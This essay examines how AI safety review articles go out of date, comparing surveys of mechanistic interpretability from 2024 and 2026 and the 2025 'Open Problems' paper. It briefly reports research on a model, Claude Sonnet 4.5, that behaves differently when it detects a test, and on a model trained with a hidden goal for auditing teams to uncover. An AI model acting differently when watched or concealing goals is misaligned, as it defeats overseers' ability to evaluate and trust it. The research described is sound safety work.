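# Review articles as guides to fast-moving AI safety research

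## What review articles offer a newcomer, and how a review goes out of date

A review article, or survey, summarises and organises other people's research and reports little or no new research. Newcomers to AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, now often start with reviews. Several of the best-known reviews are well over a hundred pages long and list dozens of contributors. A researcher arriving from statistics, law or neuroscience may read one before any of the papers it covers, and may never read most of those papers, so it matters a good deal how reliable the review is.

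Newcomers need reviews here more than in most sciences, because much of the work never appears in a journal. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer on how the field publishes, attributes this largely to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told the outlet that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. So researchers post preprints, papers made public before peer review, usually on the server arXiv, or write for the community forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. AI companies and non-profits also publish on their own websites. The bibliography of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes preprints, a 1962 RAND memorandum, posts from the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, a post from the blog of the non-profit Redwood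 Research, an essay on a personal website, a Substack newsletter and a short forum entry.

Sharing work informally serves people already in the field well enough. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, used to ask safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. But texts written for colleagues leave out what those colleagues already know, so outsiders have to find it elsewhere. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a computer-assisted analysis of the field's writings, starts from the premise that the habit of sharing ideas quickly across many media had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. It found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

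Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal representations and computations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) wrote that the most accessible introductions to the field were "scattered in a blog or list format", and offered their review as a way to reduce "research debt".

The term "research debt" comes from Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*. Conveying an idea takes effort, which they call interpretive labour, and either the explainer or the reader has to supply it. Research debt builds up when explainers supply too little. Olah and Carter reason that if N researchers all try to follow one another, each writes one explanation and reads N − 1, so each person's effort grows roughly as a + bN, where a is the effort put into explaining and b is the effort needed to understand one explanation.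 Raising a lowers b. A high b is a nuisance in a group of ten, but in a group of a thousand it makes keeping up with everyone unmanageable, so people specialise until the field fragments. Improving an explanation even slightly can save a lot of time when many people read it. If a blog post has 100,000 readers, saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours in all.

Olah and Carter count outstanding reviews, along with tutorials and textbooks, among the "staircases" that could make a subject easier to enter. They observe that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which takes as much understanding as new research does, so a good review contains original thinking as well as a summary of the literature. They also observe that few people do this work, because research communities do not treat it as a real contribution and offer no career in it.

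### Kinds of review

Surveys in computing are mostly *narrative reviews*, in which the authors choose and arrange the literature by expert judgement, without a fixed search protocol. A reader gets guidance from people who know the area, but usually cannot tell which papers they left out or why.

A *systematic review* states its search and inclusion rules in advance, so that a second team could repeat the search and find much the same studies. The format developed in clinical medicine, where it often ends in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials into one estimate. It suits a narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers mortality, but not one as broad as what is going on in AI safety.

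An *open-problems paper* organises the literature around unsolved questions that its authors think the field should work on. It is useful to someone looking for a project, provided they read it as an agenda rather than an inventory.

A *consensus report* comes from a large group, often with official nominees, and goes through many rounds of comment. The name suggests more agreement than there is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was the work of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The experts state in it that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and a disclaimer leaves ultimate responsibility with the chair. Readers benefit from a text that people with different views have tried to correct, but it is not a statement of what each of them believes.

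An *annual map* lists who is working on what, and its makers produce a new version every year. It shows the breadth of the field, the names of the people in it and the relative size of its areas, but has less room to judge whether any particular line of work is succeeding. A *living review* is one its authors mean to update continually as new work appears. Readers expect the current version to match the current literature, but it will only do so if someone is still updating it.

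These labels overlap because some describe a review's method and others its purpose or update schedule. An open-problems paper is usually also a narrative review, and a consensus report with yearly editions is somewhat like a living review.

### Search cutoff and framing

To judge how current a review is, a reader needs its *search cutoff*, the date after which its authors considered no new work. This can be months before publication. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, appeared in November 2026 and covers methods up to the middle of that year. Even a short gap can leave out important results. Work on the first International AI Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front acknowledging that o3 had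 made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he had until recently thought out of reach, and asking readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when they read the risk assessments. That report stated its cutoff, but in many narrative reviews the reader has to guess it from the newest items in the bibliography.

A review's *framing* is its choice of what counts as the field, how to divide it and which questions matter. Framing can change even when the underlying facts don't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope of *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They wanted to complement bodies that take a broader view, including a United Nations scientific panel; the excluded problems had not been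 solved. A newcomer who read only the 2026 edition would get a different idea of what AI safety is about from one who read only the 2025 edition.

There is evidence that such choices reshape a field as well as describe it. In *Creative Destruction*, the sociologists McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied what happens to a paper after a review cites it, using about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted as reviews only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite recognised experts to write. They modelled each paper's yearly citations from its age, length, journal and other traits, and looked for a change after a review cited it. For the median paper, each citation by a review meant nearly 40% fewer expected citations from then on, apparently because later researchers cited the review instead. Around 30% of the reviewed papers gained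 citations, a few of them greatly. The gains tended to go to papers that connected previously separate clusters of research, and these few papers, together with the review, came to represent the whole topic.

The study is observational, though McMahan and McFarland did control for how often a paper was associated with papers that attract reviews. It also did not cover preprints or forum posts, so the 40% figure should not be applied to AI safety. The mechanism could still apply, because citing one convenient summary instead of thirty papers is at least as tempting in a field where those papers are spread across blogs and company websites.

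Who writes the review therefore matters more. Transformer describes AI safety as a tightly connected community. It also reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with the mainstream venues and so keep reinventing existing methods. A review that drew only on the community's own writings would leave everyone who learned the subject from it unaware of those methods too.

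### Three ways of going out of date

*Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025), an interview study with researchers who have written computing surveys, sorts the changes that a survey may need into empirical, structural and interpretive updates. Each type of update addresses a different way that a survey goes out of date.

A review goes out of date most obviously when new results supersede its evidence. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone far beyond half an hour.

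A review can also go out of date because its categories no longer fit the field. Several survey authors told Fok and colleagues that an updated survey would have to reflect the shift to large language models. The revisions they proposed went as far as reorganising a whole survey into work from before and after those models.

A review can also go out of date when judgements about what matters change. Bereska and Gavves defined mechanistic interpretability by the aim of reverse-engineering networks completely and by its promise for safety. Two years later, Barez and colleagues called the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

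Newcomers will notice some kinds of outdated material in a review more easily than others. An outdated figure is fairly easy to catch because it comes with a date and a quick search turns up a later one. Outdated categories are harder to notice because the review may still describe every paper correctly but have no heading for the most active line of current work. Outdated judgements about what is important are the hardest to notice, since newcomers read the review to learn how to make those judgements.

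### A baseline from medicine

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, measured how long medical reviews stay current. They took 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each evaluating a particular drug, class of drug, device or procedure using randomised or nearly randomised trials. The median review covered 13 studies and 2,663 patients. They then looked for new evidence important enough to warrant an update, and counted each review as surviving until the first such evidence appeared, just as a study of patients counts survival until death.

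They defined the signals in advance. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in the size of the effect, for one of the review's primary outcomes or for any measure of mortality. A qualitative signal was a substantially different account of how well the treatment worked, new information about harm, or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

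Of the 100 reviews, 57 gave a signal of one kind or the other. The median time from publication to the first signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), but 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the signal had already occurred by the day of publication, because new evidence had appeared after the search ended. When measured from the end of the search instead, only 11% had a signal within two years, so a good part of the time when a review was most current had passed before it was published. Reviews in cardiovascular medicine reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others, and reviews whose original trials disagreed with one another did so at about twice the rate of those whose trials agreed. Shojania and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they worked without specialists in the topics concerned.

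The 5.5-year figure can't simply be shortened for a faster field to estimate how long an AI safety review stays current. The method behind it requires a pooled number that can be recalculated when a new trial arrives, and a narrative review of machine learning seldom contains one. It also requires an inclusion rule, so that anyone can tell which new studies would have belonged in the original review, but Fok and colleagues found that narrative surveys rarely document the choices behind their selection. Finally, the thing under study has to stay the same. A new trial of an old drug refines the estimate of the same effect, whereas a new machine-learning paper often tests a new model on a new benchmark, which leaves the earlier result correct but less interesting.

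The medical definition of a signal also leaves out categories that no longer fit, which is where narrative reviews are most vulnerable. It covers changed evidence and some changed conclusions, but not changed categories, because a question about one drug and one disease hardly ever needs redrawing. For AI safety, we can still take a review's dated claims, headings and priorities one at a time and compare them with what researchers found and wrote afterwards. This is slower, relies more on judgement and doesn't produce a survival curve, but it gives a fair idea of which parts of the review lasted.

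How much weight a reader should give a particular review depends on three things. The first is how fast it aged, counting from the search cutoff, and whether the evidence, the categories or the judgement went out of date first. The second is whose framing it reflects, given who wrote it, where they work and what they chose to leave out. The third is how many hours of expert reading and rewriting it would take to keep the review current, and who would have a reason to do that work when the published paper is being cited anyway.

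## The 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability, checked against its 2026 successor

Mechanistic interpretability is a convenient field for studying how reviews age, because two separate teams have surveyed it. Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, posted their review in April 2024 and revised it that August. Barez and colleagues published theirs in 2026 and list the earlier review among the surveys they build on. Neither Bereska nor Gavves is among the 2026 review's 27 authors, so it is a new survey rather than an update.

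Bereska and Gavves give no cutoff date for their literature search. The newest items in their bibliography date from August 2024, so that month is the fairest starting point for measuring the review's age.

### What a newcomer learned in 2024

Bereska and Gavves called their review "the first comprehensive exploration of mechanistic interpretability research". That claim is narrower than it sounds, because they mention two other reviews from about the same time and draw heavily on a 2023 survey by Räuker and colleagues of methods for interpreting the inner structure of networks. They added breadth, with about thirty pages on the field's concepts, methods, relevance to safety and unsolved problems, plus a glossary.

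A neural network passes its input through many layers, and each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars, though researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable feature. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature gets its own direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. Bereska and Gavves illustrate the idea with a toy network that must compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The more rarely each feature occurs, the more of the five the network stores, because rare features seldom interfere with each other.

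Bereska and Gavves treat *features*, rather than neurons, as the basic units of a network's representations, and define them as units that cannot be broken down further into simpler, independent factors. They decided against tying the definition to what humans can recognise, because a model may represent things for which people have no concept. They called their definition "more comprehensive and future-proof".

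They meant the aim of complete reverse engineering quite literally: the result might be a specification of the network's computation as explicit as pseudocode.

The tool they present for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Suppose a layer of the larger model produces 2,000 numbers for each word of a text. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns them into a much longer list, say 16,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original 2,000 from the few that are not zero. Training minimises

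‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original list, ĥ the rebuilt one, z the long list in between, and λ the weight of the penalty that keeps most of z at zero. Each position in z has a fixed direction in the decoder, so rebuilding h amounts to adding up a handful of directions. A person, or nowadays usually a language model, then looks at the texts that activate a given position most strongly and writes a label for it.

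Bereska and Gavves were hopeful about SAEs. They praised the method's simplicity and reported that it scaled to state-of-the-art models and could detect features relevant to safety. They also cited mathematical results on when a sparse decomposition is unique, as support for the view that SAEs uncover the "true, disentangled features" in the data. In a table of eleven methods, they rated SAEs "comprehensive" and activation patching, an older technique, "partial".

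The 2024 review also cautioned that an SAE's output was hard to check because nobody knew what the right features were, and that the sparsity penalty made SAEs underestimate how strongly a feature was active. It more bluntly criticized researchers across the field for picking convincing examples, testing methods mostly on toy models, and having no rigorous way to evaluate an explanation. It also cited Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 forum post *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. Readers who finished all thirty pages would have seen these warnings, but only after a long, encouraging account of the tools.

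### The 2026 survey

Barez and colleagues wrote a much longer review. Its conclusion starts on page 127 and its appendices, after the references, on page 178. They supply code notebooks that reproduce key findings, so newcomers can run a method as well as read about it. Their diagram of the field colours representative citations orange if the work was formally published and green if it had not been peer-reviewed. That helps outsiders because so much of the field's work appears on blogs and company websites, though the colour doesn't show whether a paper's result held up.

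The survey opens with the question of whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It treats the usual answer, yes, as largely untested, so it examines what each method allows someone to do in practice and whether they could do it just as well without looking inside the model.

The 2026 review sorts current research into six orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions. *Pragmatic* work aims to build tools that help with safety problems soon, while *ambitious* work aims for complete understanding. *Developmental* work studies how structure forms during training. *Interpretability across time* uses the same kind of evidence to predict and steer what a model will learn. *Introspective* work trains models to explain themselves, and *automated* work hands parts of the research to AI. The review recommends no orientation over the others.

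The survey still reflects a particular group's view of the field. It cites Barez's own 2026 paper for the automated orientation, and papers by Stella Biderman, one of its senior advisors, for interpretability across time. Neel Nanda and Leo Gao, whose 2025 essays represent the pragmatic and ambitious orientations, are not among the authors. The count of six orientations depends partly on which programmes people close to the survey run or take seriously, and another team might have counted four.

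### Fifteen headings compared

Searching the 2024 text for headings from the 2026 contents list shows how far the field's categories moved. Several of the headings use technical terms. A *circuit* is a part of the network whose components jointly produce some behaviour. The *logit lens* shows which next word a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a component's output from its input, and a *cross-layer transcoder* does this across many layers at once. A *crosscoder* finds one set of features shared by several layers. A *replacement model* is a copy of a model in which easier-to-read parts like these replace some of the originals. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

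Below, "present" means that the 2024 review covers the topic in much the same sense as its 2026 successor, regardless of length. "Changed" means that it covers the topic but defines, divides or judges it differently. "Absent" means that the method does not appear in the 2024 review, even if a precursor does.

| Heading in 2026 | In 2024 | What the 2024 review contains |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation hypothesis | Present | The hypothesis, with a counterexample |
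| Superposition hypothesis | Present | The hypothesis, with the toy network |
| Features as representational units | Changed | Units that nobody can break down further |
| Sparse autoencoders | Present | A full explanation with equations |
| Challenges and failure modes of SAEs | Changed | Underestimated activity and difficult evaluation |
| Transcoders | Present | One sentence |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Absent | Nothing beyond ordinary transcoders |
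| Crosscoders | Absent | Nothing |
| Interpretability by design | Present | A section on "intrinsic" interpretability |
| Circuit discovery methods | Present | Activation patching, path patching, automated search |
| Circuit discovery with replacement models | Absent | Early work combining SAEs with circuit search |
| Unified evaluation framework | Changed | A call for benchmarks and metrics |
| Logit lens | Present | An explanation, with several variants |
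| Activation verbalisers (LatentQA) | Absent | A paragraph on Patchscopes, an ancestor |
| Six research orientations | Changed | Methods used before, during and after training |

Of the fifteen headings in the 2024 review, seven are present in its 2026 successor, four have changed and four are absent. A newcomer who learned the field from Bereska and Gavves would still find eleven of them in some form about two years later.

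The count is rough. The fifteen topics are a selection from a much longer list, and a different selection would change the totals. A single sentence on transcoders counts as much as several pages on SAEs. Two teams writing in the same month would also have produced different contents lists, so not every difference is due to time. The comparison also covers only new topics, so it misses any that the 2026 contents list leaves out. For example, the 2024 review gives considerable space to the hypothesis that a model trained to predict text will come to simulate whatever produced the text, including agents with goals of their own, but the 2026 contents list has no heading for this.

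Some of the material marked "present" has lasted very well. Activation patching is the clearest case. A researcher takes two inputs that differ in one respect, say a sentence about the Colosseum in Rome and one about the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The researcher runs the model on the first and saves its activations, then runs it on the second, and then runs it on the second again with one component's activations swapped for those saved from the first. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information about the location. Barez and colleagues describe the same procedure and write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

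s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model and M a score for its output. Someone who had learned the method in 2024 would need to relearn nothing.

The hypotheses have lasted too, partly because the earlier review phrased them cautiously. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions in activation space. Bereska and Gavves presented evidence for it but called it a useful simplification. They also reported a counterexample, in which a model arranges features for the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues, drawing on many more studies, call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

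### What happened to sparse autoencoders

The recommendation of SAEs did much worse. In March 2025, seven months after the revised review, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs and made them a lower priority in its research.

Barez and colleagues collect findings from other groups that help to explain the loss of confidence. Some compare SAEs with methods that learn from labelled examples. One such method is the *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that detects a given concept in a model's activations. SAEs do not need labels, but Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that probes detected concepts better. Methods that learn from labels also often beat SAEs at *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Newer variants of the SAE rebuild activations more accurately, but Karvonen and colleagues found in 2025 that such gains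 do not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

Other findings concern whether the features are real. When researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Some features also have gaps. A feature that seems to detect words beginning with "s" may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Anyone using the first feature as a detector would get false negatives without warning. This problem, called *feature absorption*, follows from the training objective, which penalizes using one specific feature less than using a general and a specific one together.

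The mathematical support turned out to be weaker than it looked in 2024. Classical guarantees that a sparse decomposition is unique hold when the directions in the dictionary are nearly perpendicular to one another. Barez and colleagues think considerable overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models, in which case several different sets of features can account for the same activations equally well. They advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation rather than the true features, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2024 review encouraged readers to hope for.

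A related problem affected the definition of a feature. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, one feature often splits into several. A feature for the word "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. If features must be indivisible, the smaller SAE had not found one, and nobody can tell whether the larger SAE has. Barez and colleagues drop this requirement and define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects whether the model expresses it. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the structure, whereas indivisibility is very hard to test.

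Some of this was already known before August 2024. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that between 10% and 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE can be "dead", meaning they almost never become active. Bereska and Gavves cite that paper many times but don't mention this problem. The two reviews therefore differ partly in emphasis. The early SAE papers reported both successes and difficulties, and the first review covered mainly the successes.

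SAEs remain a standard tool, though researchers no longer expect them to produce a complete and correct list of a model's parts. Barez and colleagues still prefer them for exploring a model when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, where probes are useless. McDougall and colleagues released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models in 2025, the same year DeepMind lowered the method's priority.

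### Circuit tracing with replacement models

While confidence in ordinary SAEs was falling, related methods opened a line of work that the 2024 review had no heading for. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but does not explain how the model computed them. Much of that computation happens in components called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position in the text. *Attention*, the other main component, moves information between positions.

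In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders to replace all the MLPs of a model. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. In the resulting replacement model, a researcher can trace how features influence one another and, eventually, the prediction of the next word. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features active on a particular prompt and the strength of the connections between them. Earlier methods could usually identify only whole components, and the researcher had to work out what each one did.

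The diagram's reliability depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. The replacement model can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only because the researchers copy over the original's attention patterns and normalisation values and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features missed. When they relied entirely on the transcoders in an 18-layer model, the most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Barez and colleagues also point out that a graph built this way treats attention as given, so it can show what information moved between words but not why.

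The method is expensive as well. A model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for every layer they can write to. If d is the number of activations at each layer and e the factor by which the transcoder expands them, the total number of parameters is

N = (e·d²/2)(L² + 3L).

For 18 layers this comes to 189·e·d². Eighteen separate transcoders, one per layer, would need 36·e·d², about a fifth of that. Training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized open model, took roughly 3,844 hours on high-end graphics processors. Barez and colleagues found only a few applications beyond the original work, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of training the transcoders at scale.

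The missing heading matters, but less than its prominence in 2026 might suggest. A newcomer relying on the 2024 review would not know about the most detailed method available for tracing a computation from prompt to answer, but would also not have learned to overestimate it.

Activation verbalisers are in a similar position, because the heading is new and already in some doubt. Bereska and Gavves gave a paragraph to Patchscopes, an earlier method that used a model's own text generation to explain its internal representations. Researchers have since trained models specifically to answer questions about activations. In 2026, however, Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools gave AI agents no advantage over reading a model's transcripts when predicting its behaviour. Li and colleagues showed that a model can pass the standard tests for verbalisers without access to the activations.

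### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

The two reviews differ most on what the research is for. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Barez and colleagues summarize it as arguing that researchers can improve safety without fully understanding a model, and that they should pick tasks that they can test on today's models and that resemble the problems they expect from more powerful ones. They should then use whatever method works best, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

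One example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose safety results were hard to interpret because it behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations connected with this awareness, then suppressed that direction to see how the model behaved without it. They did not explain how the model recognised a test, and did not need to for this purpose. In another case, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Because the organisers knew the goal, they could compare the teams' techniques, which is seldom possible when nobody knows a model's goals.

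This way of working soon had its own entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly overview of the field. The entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on the approach full time. It describes the approach as using lightweight tools such as probes and steering on concrete safety problems, instead of pursuing complete reverse engineering, the goal by which Bereska and Gavves had defined mechanistic interpretability.

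Gao defended that goal in an essay of the same year, arguing that partial understanding cannot guarantee that a more capable system is safe, because the danger may lie in the part nobody understands. Even if a steering direction makes one model behave well in one test, a second mechanism could take over in other situations. Gao accepted that current tools fall far short of complete understanding, and proposed starting with fairly loose measures of success, making steady progress on them, and tightening them as methods improved. One such measure is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

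The two sides disagree partly about safety and partly about how research makes progress. If the main worry is a model that hides its intentions, Gao has a strong point, since finding no sign of deception with an incomplete tool proves little. But the tools are still far from complete. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and a mechanism that matters for safety could easily be in the rest. The pragmatic approach produces usable results sooner, but its practice tasks may not resemble the eventual problem.

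Building models that are easier to understand from the start may offer a middle ground. Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which most connections are exactly zero, and found that the circuits for particular tasks became much smaller and easier to read. At the same level of performance, larger models of this kind had simpler circuits than smaller ones. So far the method needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and it is difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

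The 2024 definition described fairly well what many people in the field were then trying to do, but by 2026 it described one of six orientations. Barez and colleagues ask only that mechanistic work engage with a model's internals and test causal claims by intervening on them. They don't specify how complete the understanding has to be.

### How long each part lasted

Evidence overturned the 2024 review's hopeful assessment of SAEs after seven months, before any of its other main judgements. That is far shorter than the 5.5-year median for medical reviews, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Results that Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 had also already made the assessment weaker than readers of the review could tell.

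The categories began to go out of date even sooner, mostly because they lacked newer methods. Barez and colleagues date the first crosscoders to 2024, which puts them within about four months of the revised review. Circuit tracing with replacement models followed in 2025. Neither made an existing heading wrong, so a reader only had to add them to what they had learned.

One classification that stopped being useful is Bereska and Gavves's division of methods by whether researchers apply them before, during or after training. It is still accurate, but it puts both sides of the main disagreement of 2025 under the same heading, because pragmatic and ambitious researchers both work largely on already trained models. Someone choosing a project or a supervisor in 2026 would want to know which of the two approaches a group believes in.

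The interpretation was out of date by 2025, when a leading team argued openly that complete reverse engineering was the wrong target. It is harder to say when it began to go out of date. In 2023, critics had already questioned the link between understanding and safety, and Hase and colleagues had found that locating where a model stores a fact does not tell researchers where best to edit it. Bereska and Gavves cite this result only in passing. In the later survey, Barez and colleagues use it to support the more cautious conclusion that explaining a mechanism does not automatically bring control over it.

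The 2024 review's criticisms of the field needed the least correction. Bereska and Gavves wrote that researchers picked favourable examples and lacked rigorous evaluation. Barez and colleagues make the same two criticisms and add that many papers omit simple baselines. They propose judging every method on five criteria: whether it attributes a behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable the result is, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Judging methods this way is not yet common practice.

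Some parts of the 2024 review would have taken much more work to keep current than others. Someone who knew the methods could have added paragraphs on crosscoders and replacement models fairly quickly. The section on SAEs needed rewriting, as did the definition of a feature and the table that called SAEs comprehensive. The change in the field's aims would have meant revising the abstract, the introduction and the explanation of why interpretability matters for safety, and the two authors would have had to decide whether they still held the views they had expressed there.

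## "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025) and whose framing it carries

The next large review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, came from a much bigger group, with 29 authors from 18 organisations. They posted it in January 2025, and it appeared that September in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal that publishes many AI safety reviews. They name nine other recent reviews, including the one by Bereska and Gavves, and describe their own as more forward-looking because it also considers which directions the field should prioritise. Newcomers are therefore likely to use it to decide what to work on.

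### Who made it, and what they agreed on

The paper ends with a statement of who did what. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research managed the project, did much of the planning, writing and editing, and combined the other contributors' perspectives where necessary. Bilal Chughtai drew all the figures and contributed substantially to the writing, editing and "framing". All 29 authors helped draft and edit various sections and commented on versions of the manuscript. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences paid for the work and gave feedback at several stages. Six of the authors were at Apollo, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, and nine gave a university as their affiliation.

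Below the abstract, Sharkey and colleagues describe the review as "a synthesis of their views by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences" and add that it does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution.

So the 29 names show less agreement than they seem to. Each author presumably thought the paper good enough to sign, but readers can't tell which of them would defend a given sentence. The paper contains no vote on the problems, no ranking and no dissenting notes. It mentions some disputes, such as whether feature splitting is really a problem, but doesn't say whether both sides are represented among the authors. In one place it reports "broad agreement" that the field still has to work out how to divide a network into its basic units, but the evidence it gives is how much effort researchers have put into the question. That shows they find the question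 important, not that they agree about it.

Co-authoring *Open Problems* did not tie researchers closely to its framing. Neel Nanda, one of its authors, published his pragmatic vision for the field later the same year. It does not contradict *Open Problems* outright, but the two texts would lead a newcomer to rather different projects.

The disclaimer is still useful. It probably helped people from competing research programmes work on one document, and it identifies who combined their contributions. Readers should treat the list of problems as one that 29 specialists found reasonable, and its arrangement as mainly Apollo's.

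### How the frame is built

Sharkey and colleagues start by defining understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This definition does not require a complete description of the network, unlike Bereska and Gavves's stated aim.

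"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" divides interpretability research into three threads. The first builds models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees. The second explains individual decisions, for example by working out which parts of an image led a model to its answer. The third, which the paper calls mechanistic, explains how a model solves a general class of problems. It relies on the hypothesis that deep learning models can handle new cases because they reuse the same computations across many cases. If that is right, researchers who explain a shared computation also learn something about how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried yet.

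Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to mechanistic interpretability. In *reverse engineering*, researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does. In *concept-based interpretability*, they start with a concept the network might use and look for the part that corresponds to it, often with a linear probe.

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" argues that reverse engineering is necessary because networks may solve problems in ways that people would not think of. Its clearest example is a small model trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. People might do this with simple carries, but the model had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so nobody would have trained a probe to look for it.

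This is a good argument that concept-based methods will miss things, but a weaker one that safety work has to wait for reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge this later, writing that even shallow descriptions based on correlations could flag potentially dangerous reasoning, and that such evaluations are probably feasible already.

Reverse engineering has three steps. *Decomposition* splits the network into simpler parts. *Description* produces a hypothesis about what a part does, based on what activates it, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. *Validation* tests the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis fails, researchers revise it or the decomposition. For example, Cammarata and colleagues thought they had found the parts of an image model that detect curves, and in 2020 they tested this by replacing those parts with simple handmade ones.

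Validation is a separate step because a description can be convincing but wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in a language model and asked what the direction meant. The answers differed greatly depending on which dataset the texts came from. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

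Sharkey and colleagues discuss sparse autoencoders under decomposition, together with transcoders and crosscoders. They call these the leading family of methods but list eight limitations, including how much information the methods lose. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The review appeared two months before Google DeepMind published its negative results, so its readers had much better warning than readers of the 2024 review.

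### The centre and the edges

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" treats methods and foundations as central, judging by the space it gives them. They come first and take up roughly 60% of the main text, while applications take about 30% and social, political and philosophical questions about 10%. Within the part on methods, reverse engineering gets around eight times as much space as concept-based interpretability.

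For a rough comparison, the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, the yearly overview of the field, lists 77 outputs from that year under reverse engineering and sparse coding and 26 under concept-based interpretability, a ratio of about three to one. These counts cover finished work rather than open problems, and some of the other headings, such as lie detection, could arguably count as concept-based. Even so, concept-based work seems to have been a larger share of what researchers did than of what *Open Problems* discussed.

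The priority given to reverse engineering also affects what counts as a flaw. In *circuit discovery*, researchers choose a task and look for the part of the network that performs it. Sharkey and colleagues list the human choice of task among the method's problems. They cite evidence that a circuit can match the model's average performance on a task but poorly predict its behaviour on individual examples. They suggest learning from the network itself how to divide its behaviour into tasks. But someone who wants to detect deception has good reason to start with a human idea of deception.

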